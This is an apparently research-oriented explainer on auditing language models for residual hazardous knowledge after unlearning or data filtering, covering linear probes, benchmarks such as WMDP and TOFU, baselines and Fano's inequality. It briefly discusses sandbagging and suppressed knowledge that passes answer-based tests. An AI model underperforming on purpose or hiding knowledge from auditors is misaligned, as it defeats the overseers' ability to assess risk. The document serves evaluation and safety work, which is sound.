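# Probing language models for residual hazardous knowledge, and how far obfuscated activations undermine the test

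## Unlearning, data filtering and the question of what a model still knows

Large language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts, called hazardous knowledge, would materially help a person cause mass harm. Researchers study hazardous knowledge through proxy questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, because a public test built from the real material would itself be dangerous. Developers reduce this knowledge in two main ways. Data filtering removes the material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. The usual way to check whether either method worked is to give the model an exam. A more thorough check searches the numbers the model computes internally, often with a simple classifier called a linear probe, for answers that the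 model does not give.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model, on four-choice biosecurity questions before and after unlearning. Its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Suppose an auditor receives only the second model. Four explanations fit its low score. The model may never have learned the material, because its training data did not include it. Unlearning may have erased the knowledge. The knowledge may be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the network but a later step of the computation keeps it out of the answer. Or the model may have the answer and refuse to give it, as chat models are trained to do with dangerous requests.

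Suppression and refusal both leave residual knowledge, which is targeted knowledge that is still present in some form. The main difference is that a refusing model openly declines to answer, while a suppressed one gives a wrong answer or nonsense. For an auditor, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) counts as suppression, because the output looks like an ordinary mistake. A cleverly worded prompt can get past a refusal, and a little further training can sometimes undo suppression, but neither can recover knowledge from a model that was never trained on the material.

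### How text becomes activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The older GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the newer Qwen3-0.6B has 28. In every layer, attention lets each position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position, so the vector is a running total of what the layers have contributed so far. An activation is that vector at one layer and one token position.

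After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by giving token i, with score z_i, the probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary. For the exam above, Li and colleagues took the highest-scoring of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer. The mark therefore depends on those four scores, and the examiner sees none of the computation that produced them.

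Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, summarise earlier work on how models recall a fact. That work found that information about the subject of a sentence is strongest in the earlier layers, information about the object is strongest in early to middle layers, and the last token matters most from the middle layers onward. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changes at a deep layer, such as layer 30, failed to erase knowledge in multilingual models, because earlier layers had already retrieved it and the deep ones mainly produced the words of a particular language. A change near the output can therefore stop a model from giving an answer while earlier layers still contain the information.

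A model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use, whereas its activations exist only while it processes a given text. A model that correctly completes "this person grew up in the city of" with no help from the prompt draws on its weights. But information in the activations can also come from the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when the prompt supplied it. On such a prompt, a probe could find the answer in the activations of a model that never learned it.

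Four-choice questions pose a milder version of the same difficulty. The right answer always appears among the options, so the auditor has to show that the activations mark it as right. The auditor can also make the opposite error and miss an association that the weights hold, because if a prompt fails to elicit the association, no inspection of the activations on that prompt will find it.

### Keeping knowledge out and taking it out

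Data filtering happens before or during training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents. They drew up a list of telltale terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. One version of the method passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained.

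Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph. A model can also learn from small fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from English pages that quoted it. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A small classifier marks the tokens in the corpus that belong to the unwanted subject. The developer can then keep a marked token in the model's input without training the model to predict it, or replace the token with a blank placeholder. The classifier has to mark whole phrases as well as keywords, such as all three words of "insert the catheter".

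Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to filter it out of the training data while keeping biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. They did slightly worse in biology, with no detectable loss in other subjects. When they replaced medical tokens with blanks, an unfiltered model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training compute to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents instead, it needed about one thirtieth. The gap widened as the models grew, which is encouraging, though even the largest was far smaller than a current commercial model.

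The Chinese laboratory Moonshot provides one recent, rather mixed example at commercial scale. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage that shapes an already capable model. The cuts probably applied to that stage. If so, they left in place whatever K3 had already learned.

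Unlearning suits a developer who already has a trained model and does not want to start again. The material to remove is the forget set; the material to keep is the retain set. In exact unlearning, as Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, describe it, the developer retrains from scratch on the retain set alone. That produces a reference model, the standard for real ignorance, but it costs as much as the original training. Practical methods only approximate it, mostly by further training on a two-part objective:

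loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss falls as the model stays close to the original on everything else, and α sets the balance between them. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent directly raises the model's prediction error on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the forget text less likely while limiting how far the model drifts from the original. RMU, the method behind the Zephyr scores, disturbs the activations on hazardous text. None of these objectives requires removing the knowledge from the weights. They reward a model for appearing to lack the knowledge on the forget set, at the output or at one internal layer, and training may achieve that more easily without erasing it.

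### Three test beds

Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from a few public benchmarks. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues, has 3,668 four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and left out anything sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together.

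*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores an unlearned model on six criteria, including whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data.

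TOFU tests unlearning on facts about invented authors. Because the researchers control the only source of these facts, they can train a reference model without them, using little compute. WMDP doesn't allow this, because nobody can list every page from which Zephyr learned its virology.

### Why answers alone do not settle the matter

Many different computations can lead a model to the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that a model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can produce identical output. A refusal doesn't show which explanation is right either. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and those trained with blanked-out tokens refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model, though they had little medical knowledge to withhold. Maini and colleagues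 raise the same worry about a model that always abstains when a user asks about a given person.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tests this directly with models whose internal state is known in advance. The facts were the birth cities of invented people, with 12 possible cities. One model learned all the facts, while reference models were trained without those about 48 of the people. Other models learned all the facts and then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen. Those layers still encoded the facts exactly as before, so changes to the upper layers could only suppress the knowledge, not remove it from the model.

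Kaleem then compared the suppressed models with a reference model using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores do not distinguish the models. It was 0.52 to 0.55 on the original questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on reworded ones, so a test based on the answers would have passed models that still held every fact. The models were small (GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B), but the argument does not depend on size. If a suppressed model with 124 million parameters can pass such a test, passing it does not prove erasure.

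An examiner can learn more from the full output probabilities. A model that was never trained on information about a person should not rank that person's true birth city unusually low, but the suppressed models did. In Qwen3, they gave the correct city an average log-probability of about −70, compared with −11.4 in the reference model. Lee and colleagues allow for the same effect in MUSE and call it over-unlearning. An abnormally low probability for a text reveals that someone tried to remove it. However, this signal requires a reference model, and it reveals tampering more clearly than it reveals what knowledge remains. Every unlearned model in Kaleem's study showed it, regardless of the unlearning method.

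More prompting can show that a model still has a piece of knowledge, but not that the knowledge is gone. Even after a thousand failed attempts, a reworded question, a password or a trick may bring the answer back, as may a few steps of further training.

That asymmetry makes "erased" ambiguous, and researchers define it differently. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger restores it, and so classifies RMU and NPO as erasure, while accepting that light further training can restore some of the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, more strictly reserves "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set, and classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression. A model can therefore meet Dingeto's definition but not the survey's. The stricter standard is better for hazardous knowledge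 wherever an adversary can retrain the model, which is always the case once the weights are public.

An auditor who holds the weights can run the model on a question and record the activations at every layer. If a probe can pick out the right answer from those activations well above chance while the model's outputs stay at chance, suppression or refusal is a more likely explanation than absence of the knowledge. Li and colleagues probed their unlearned models for this reason, noting that a model may retain hazardous knowledge and still refuse to answer.

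### Who would need such an audit

The developer is the first to need the test and has everything required to run it: the weights, the training data and the money to train a reference model. The developer needs the test most before an open release, because it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

Outside evaluators are in a weaker position. Some are government bodies, such as the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anyone with enough hardware can read the activations of a model whose weights are public, but evaluators of a closed model depend on what the company allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,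 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that they often get limited access and information, and little time.

European rules may give outside evaluators more access to models' internals. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent evaluation of systemic risks, with some exceptions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), summarising the Code, lists activations, gradients and output scores among the kinds of access that evaluators should receive. Charnock and colleagues object that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could begin enforcement, including demands for access to models. Even with access, a regulator or outside evaluator will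 usually have to judge the activations without an otherwise identical model that was never trained on the forget set.

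## How a linear probe works and what its result proves

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations without changing the model. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Early studies of language models used probes to look for grammatical information, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. An audit for residual knowledge is more demanding, because the probe has to pick out the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong or refuses to answer. The auditor then has to show that the answer came from the model rather than from the wording of the question or the probe's training.

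### Building the probe

The auditor first needs texts with known labels. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *LUMOS* using OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data is public. For each multiple-choice question, they wrote one text that paired it with the correct answer, labelled 1, and one that paired it with a wrong answer, labelled 0. Where possible, they used a wrong answer that the model had produced itself. They ran every text through the model and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer.

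The last token is a natural place to read the activations, since attention lets that position collect information from everything before it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) instead averages the activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compares the last token with the mean, the maximum and a weighted average over all positions. An average can dilute information found at only one position, while a probe at the last token misses anything the model computed earlier and did not carry forward.

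Each text now corresponds to a list x of d numbers, with d = 4,096 for a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers usually rescale the entries to a common spread, so that a few large ones do not dominate. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability p that the answer is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w is the list of weights and b is an offset. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the average loss, usually with a penalty on large weights. The loss is −log p for a text labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a text labelled 0. The probe divides the d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, and only movement towards or away from that boundary changes the score.

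A probe's accuracy on its training data does not prove that it will work on new questions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any d + 1 points, whatever their labels. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe on them could perfectly fit 4,000 examples with random labels. The auditor therefore divides the questions into a training set for fitting the probe, a development set for choosing settings such as the layer, and a test set for scoring the final probe once.

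The split between training and test sets has to keep related texts together. If two wordings of a question fall in different sets, the probe may only recognise the question. The correct and incorrect versions of a question should be in the same set, and so should questions about the same person or virus if their answers are related. Tsatsos grouped 450 safe and unsafe prompts by the alarming words they shared and tested each probe only on a group left out of its training.

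Ye and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each layer and kept the one that best ranked correct answers above wrong ones on the development set, as measured by AUROC. They reported the average probability that this probe gave to the correct answers in the test set. A probe that had learned nothing would average about 50%, because half of its training texts were correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 80% to 83% on facts from the training data and 61% to 64% on later events. On facts about subjects that appeared only once in the training data, the average was 84%, although the model answered only 54% of questions about those facts correctly.

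Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rare facts that it fails to express. The gap between trained facts and later events supports this conclusion. However, the 84% and the 54% are not directly comparable. The 84% is an average probability, for which total ignorance gives about 50%, while the 54% is the share of four-choice questions answered correctly, for which guessing gives 25%. The later events should have scored near 50%, since the model could not have known about them. The probe may have picked up cues in the wording. It may also have detected which option the model preferred, because many of the wrong answers were the model's own.

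To get a figure comparable with an exam mark, an auditor can score all four question-and-answer texts and count how often the correct one scores highest. Guessing then gives 25%, as in the exam. It also helps to leave out questions that the model could never answer. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who were looking for signs of spam and dishonesty, kept only items on which the model already had the right belief, so that their probes would not measure ignorance by mistake. An auditor of unlearning can apply the same filter to the model as it was before unlearning, since a fact it never knew cannot show whether unlearning worked.

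### Topic, membership and the correct answer

Suppose the forget set consists of virology papers. An auditor could train one probe to predict whether a text is about virology, another to predict whether it belongs to the forget set, and another to predict which answer to a virology question is correct. Any of these probes could score well on an unlearned model, and the auditor could easily take any of the scores as evidence of retained knowledge.

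A probe that detects only a question's topic gives the weakest evidence of hazardous knowledge. A model trained on no virology papers can still distinguish a question about viruses from one about football, because the words differ. A model also has to recognise a dangerous topic to refuse it, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did with medicine.

Forget-set membership is a more informative label, but it describes the data rather than the facts in it. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) train their probes on this label in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. One of their examples is a question about the writing style of Xin Lee Williams, an invented author from TOFU. After unlearning, the probe still gives the question an 85% probability of belonging to the forget set. This suggests that the model was once trained on text about Williams, which matters for privacy,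 but it doesn't reveal how Williams writes.

A probe may also be able to identify forget-set text for reasons unrelated to memory. The forget set may differ in subject or style from the texts the auditor compares it with. An unlearning method that disturbs the activations on forget-set text, as RMU does, may also make that text detectable. Goel and colleagues address the first problem with a reference model, on which their measure of residual information falls almost to zero.

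A probe tests a model's knowledge directly when it is trained to predict the correct answer to a question. The evidence is strong because the test facts are new to the probe. Suppose an auditor trains a probe on questions about which animals 200 viruses infect, then tests it on 50 other viruses. The probe cannot learn the new answers from the first 200 viruses, so if it scores well above chance, either the model's activations indicated the correct answers or the wording of the questions hinted at them. The wording cannot help if a researcher invents the facts and draws them at random, but it might in ordinary exam questions.

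### What the words give away

The most useful control is a second classifier that receives only the text, with the same labels and data split as the probe. Tsatsos's October 2026 study shows how much this comparison can change the interpretation of a result. The study tests probes that detect harmful requests, so its labels are closer to topic than to knowledge, but cues in the wording can inflate the score of a correct-answer probe in the same way.

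Tsatsos trained probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using XSTest, a set of prompts in which keywords are unreliable because the safe prompts contain alarming words too. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. On this test, the probes detected something that simple text classifiers could not. They reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which counted short runs of characters, reached 0.73, and one that used only the prompt's length reached 0.51.

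Tsatsos then applied the same probes to OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts that includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, while the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes' advantage over the classifier, which had been 0.15 to 0.20 on the first set, was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they had partly learned to detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

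The threshold did not transfer either. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An auditor who sets a pass mark on one set of questions should not assume it means the same thing on another.

An earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al., 2025), found that probes for malicious requests relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words, and that simple word counts did about as well. In one set of tests, the probes' accuracy fell from over 99% to between 18% and 37% once the researchers controlled for these patterns. Tsatsos's results are more favourable to probes, but only where the test prompts were designed so that keyword matching would fail.

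A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly can also give misleading results by relying on features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained such probes on Qwen3-1.7B. On questions about things from before the model's training cutoff, the probes did better than always guessing the more common outcome, but most of that advantage disappeared when they were compared with a classifier based on features of the prompt. This may be because the prompt indicates how easy a question is.

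In a multiple-choice exam, the correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or the same phrase may be correct in several questions. An auditor can look for such cues by training a text classifier on the same question-and-answer pairs. If the classifier scores 40% on four-choice questions, a probe that scores 42% adds very little. The classifier should be strong, because a weak baseline exaggerates how much the probe adds.

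### Random labels, untrained networks and many layers

A probe may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar could not predict these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

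The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have achieved nearly all of its score on the real task by memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, possibly because the first made individual words easier to identify.

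This control needs to be adapted for facts. If an auditor gives every question its own random label, a probe of any capacity will score at chance on new questions. The auditor has to attach each random label to something that appears in both training and test questions, such as an author's name or the text of an answer. The control then measures how well the probe could score by recognising that author or answer.

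*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) follows the same reasoning. Its probes predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, and the success rate varies with token position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of its controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link with individual questions. Probes trained on unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for a multiple-choice exam would shuffle labels among answers that share a letter or a subject.

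Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines, but object that control tasks, which use random tags, are trivial and unlike real language. A probe does best on them by memorising the words and guessing the most common tag for any new one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another objection. Its probes did much worse on the random tags when they read activations from a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so selectivity is not a pure measure of the probe's power.

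An untrained network is a useful control. Its weights are random, so they encode no facts, but different words still produce different activations. A probe can exploit those differences, and any success it has doesn't depend on learned knowledge. This control sets a low bar, though, because a trained model represents English far better than a random one, even on subjects it hasn't learned. A probe on the trained model may therefore beat one on the untrained network without detecting any facts.

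Probing a different trained model can give a stricter baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes to predict which of two kinds of response a 70-billion-parameter model would give. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, reached 83% to 87% in the later layers. The same kind of probe reached 72% on a 1-billion-parameter model that had not produced the responses, which suggests that the prompts provided much of the signal. For factual questions, this control can be too strict because the smaller model may have learned some of the same facts. A reference model avoids that problem.

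Choosing the best layer on the same questions used to report accuracy also inflates the result. Suppose the activations contain nothing useful and the auditor tests a probe on 200 questions with two equally common labels. By luck alone, the measured accuracy will typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points around 50%, and the best of 28 independent probes would score about 57%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real effect is usually smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on other data. Picking the best layer inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. That hardly matters for a probe at 80%, but it could account for a good part of a result only slightly above chance.

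Choosing the layer on development data removes this bias. The auditor can also shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and see how often the shuffled data does as well. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ran 200 shuffles, and from layer 16 onward the real accuracy beat every one. The smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also compared real and shuffled labels, using small models trained on artificial sequence tasks. On a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, the real probes scored at least 99.97%, while the average for shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%.

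### From accuracy to information

Fano's inequality converts a probe's accuracy into a minimum amount of information that the activations contain about the correct answer. Let Y be the correct answer, Z the activation and e the probe's error rate. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is before the activation is known. It is one bit for two equally likely answers and two bits for four. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is the average number of bits by which the activation reduces that uncertainty.

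Suppose someone receives the probe's guess and wants to know the true answer. They first need to learn whether the guess is wrong, which takes at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, they need to know which of the other k − 1 answers is right, and that takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits. Whatever uncertainty this leaves out, the activation must have removed:

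I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(k − 1)

For two equally common labels, the last term is zero. An accuracy of 80% gives h(0.2) = 0.72, so the activations hold at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the label. For four equally common answers, an accuracy of 30% is five points above chance, but the minimum is only 2 − 0.88 − 1.11, or about 0.01 bits, so the activations may hold almost no information about the answer.

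| Accuracy | Minimum information, two balanced labels | Minimum information, four balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.96 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.37 bits |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the true accuracy. With 200 test questions, a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. At the lower end of that range, the two-label minimum is 0.18 bits instead of 0.28. A score of 30% on 200 four-choice questions is compatible with guessing, and the auditor would need about 300 questions to rule out guessing at that score. The formula needs an accuracy as input, so it does not work with an AUROC.

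Goel and colleagues give a looser form of the inequality, which replaces h(e) with its largest possible value, one bit. In this form, the error rate is at least H(Y) − I(Y; Z) − 1, with entropy and information measured in bits. A label with two values has at most one bit of entropy, so this lower bound is never above zero and doesn't restrict the error rate for the membership label in their study. They are still right that an accurate probe requires information in the activations, but proving it for this label requires the tighter form.

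Mutual information between the activations and the label does not show that the model knows the subject. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so with fixed weights they cannot contain more information about the label than the prompt does. A question and a proposed answer already determine whether the answer is correct, and anyone who knows the subject can tell. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Even an untrained network that preserved the text could therefore have as much mutual information with the label as the prompt has.

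An answer is easier to extract from a model that knows it. The model's activations may separate correct from incorrect answers so clearly that a simple probe trained on other facts can tell them apart. "Decodable" therefore has a clear meaning only when the auditor specifies which kinds of probe are allowed. Fano's inequality converts a probe's accuracy into a lower bound, in bits, on the information in the activations, but it cannot replace the controls. Subtracting a text-only classifier's bound from the probe's doesn't replace them either, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the true difference.

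### What a failed probe leaves open

Under Fano's inequality, a probe's accuracy sets only a minimum on the information in the activations. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing, since another method might do better. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when linear probes fail, while looking for a way to remove a concept, such as gender, from a model's activations with as little other change as possible.

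Belrose and colleagues say that activations linearly guard a label when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores the activations and gives the same probabilities every time. The definition covers every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. They prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. For a correct-answer probe, the condition is that correct and wrong answers have the same average activation.

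If every class has the same mean, a linear probe does no better than it would by making the same prediction every time. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class.

The converse also has a simple proof for two labels and the logistic loss. Let q be the share of texts labelled 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ the class means. If we add small weights w to a probe that always predicts q, the loss changes, to a first approximation, by −q(1 − q) w · (μ₁ − μ₀). If the means differ, choosing w in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant was not the best linear predictor.

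Two classes can have equal means even when the data still contain the information needed to tell them apart. Suppose four points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are equally common, and each is labeled with the product of its coordinates. The first two have the label +1 and the last two have −1. Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the theorem applies, and a fitted logistic regression gives every point a probability of 50%, while a classifier that multiplies the coordinates labels every point correctly.

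The theorem concerns loss, and a linear rule can still beat chance on accuracy. Predicting +1 only when the coordinates add up to more than 1 gets three of the four points right. By Fano's inequality, that 75% accuracy implies at least 0.19 bits of information about the label, although the points contain a full bit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC. If the correct answers lie at 1, 1 and −2 on some scale and the wrong ones all lie at 0, both means are 0, yet a correct answer outranks a wrong one two times out of three. A fully fitted logistic probe would still give every training example the same score, so its AUROC on that data would be exactly 0.5. When something has made the means equal, that 0.5 is guaranteed and provides no evidence about other readers.

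The four points also resemble a practical problem. The first coordinate could stand for the subject, with 1 for virology and −1 for cybersecurity, and the second for a signal of the correct answer that has opposite signs in the two subjects. A probe trained on both subjects together finds nothing, while a separate probe for each subject is always right. He et al. found real cases in image models where pooling hid information. After they removed the average difference between chest X-rays with and without a chest tube, a classifier could still detect which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. An auditor who gets a negative result on all the questions together should therefore also fit a separate probe for each subject.

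A language model may encode information that only a nonlinear probe can find. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear probes with nonlinear ones (small neural networks) on information about words and their grammatical forms, in models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. The linear probes were at least as selective in most models and layers, with exceptions, notably in Turkish. A linear probe may therefore miss little in an unaltered model. The result is weaker evidence about an unlearned model, because unlearning may have changed the activations that a probe would use.

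*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines guardedness as the failure of a specific family of classifiers and recommends extreme care in interpreting it. A failed linear probe likewise shows only that this kind of classifier did not find the answer at the layer and token position tested, with the prompts used.

### Facts that are missing at the name

Token position matters because a model can memorise a fact without encoding it where an auditor would look. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a place of work. The researchers trained models from scratch on short biographies that gave these facts, and then trained them to answer questions about half of the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

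When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Yet the GPT-2-sized model correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Larger models, more passes through the data and different training settings did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with varied wording and sentence order, the share of correct answers rose to 96.6%.

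Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to explain the difference. They gave the model a biography and tried to predict each fact from the last layer at several points in the text. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate at the earlier points, close to the 1.5% expected from always guessing the most common employer. Just before the employer's name, its accuracy was nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, such as those giving the birth date and university, instead of to the person. When the model had been trained on five varied and reordered biographies per person, the probe was nearly 100% accurate from the first point tested, before the text had stated any of the facts.

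These probes were slightly stronger than ordinary linear ones because they could also make a small adjustment to the model's input vectors, but they still failed. An auditor who probed the single-biography model at a person's name would not have found the person's employer, even though the model could complete that person's biography correctly. The fact was in the weights, but it appeared in the activations only after the right lead-in. Prompts that imitate the style of the original documents may therefore reveal knowledge that direct questions miss, provided the lead-in does not contain the answer.

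This may matter less for a model trained on the open web, where many pages describe the same fact in different ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that variety can help even with facts that appear in only one form. Adding varied biographies of a second group of 100,000 people raised accuracy on the original group from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the original group's biographies stayed the same. That could help explain why Ye and colleagues' probes did as well on subjects that appeared once in the training data as on common ones. But their texts contained the full question and a proposed answer, which gave the model much more information than a name would. A probe on short questions is most likely to miss a technical detail that appears in a single document, in a style unlike the rest of the training data.

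## What linear probes have found in unlearned models

Linear probes have recovered answers from some unlearned models almost as well as from the originals, but have recovered almost nothing from others. Part of the difference comes from the unlearning methods, since some disrupt a model's computation from the early layers and others only in the late layers. The rest comes from the tests, since researchers have trained their probes on different labels and few have checked how the same probe would score on a model never trained on the forget set.

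### The model that was meant to forget Harry Potter

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter series, using passages in which generic text replaced the names and details specific to the books. GPT-4 then judged how much the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages revealed about the series. The new model, known as "Who's Harry Potter", scored 77% lower than the original.

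In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that this measure favoured the method, because a high score required the words that training had taught the model to avoid. They had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answer came from outside the Harry Potter books in the easy version (such as "Garfield" for the name of Harry's owl) and from inside them in the hard version (such as "Errol", another owl). They then trained a linear probe at every layer of both models, using the activation at the last token.

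On the easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. On the hard ones, they were less accurate on the unlearned model by a noticeable but fairly small margin. The probes on both models were more accurate than the original model's own answers. Lynch and colleagues also tried probes that find a direction without labels. These did well on the easy questions, but their accuracy fell sharply at some layers of the unlearned model, perhaps because they had picked up an unrelated feature.

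The easy questions are weak evidence of retained knowledge, because a model could reject Garfield from a vague familiarity with Harry Potter, without having been trained on the books. The gap appeared on the hard questions, which test knowledge of the books.

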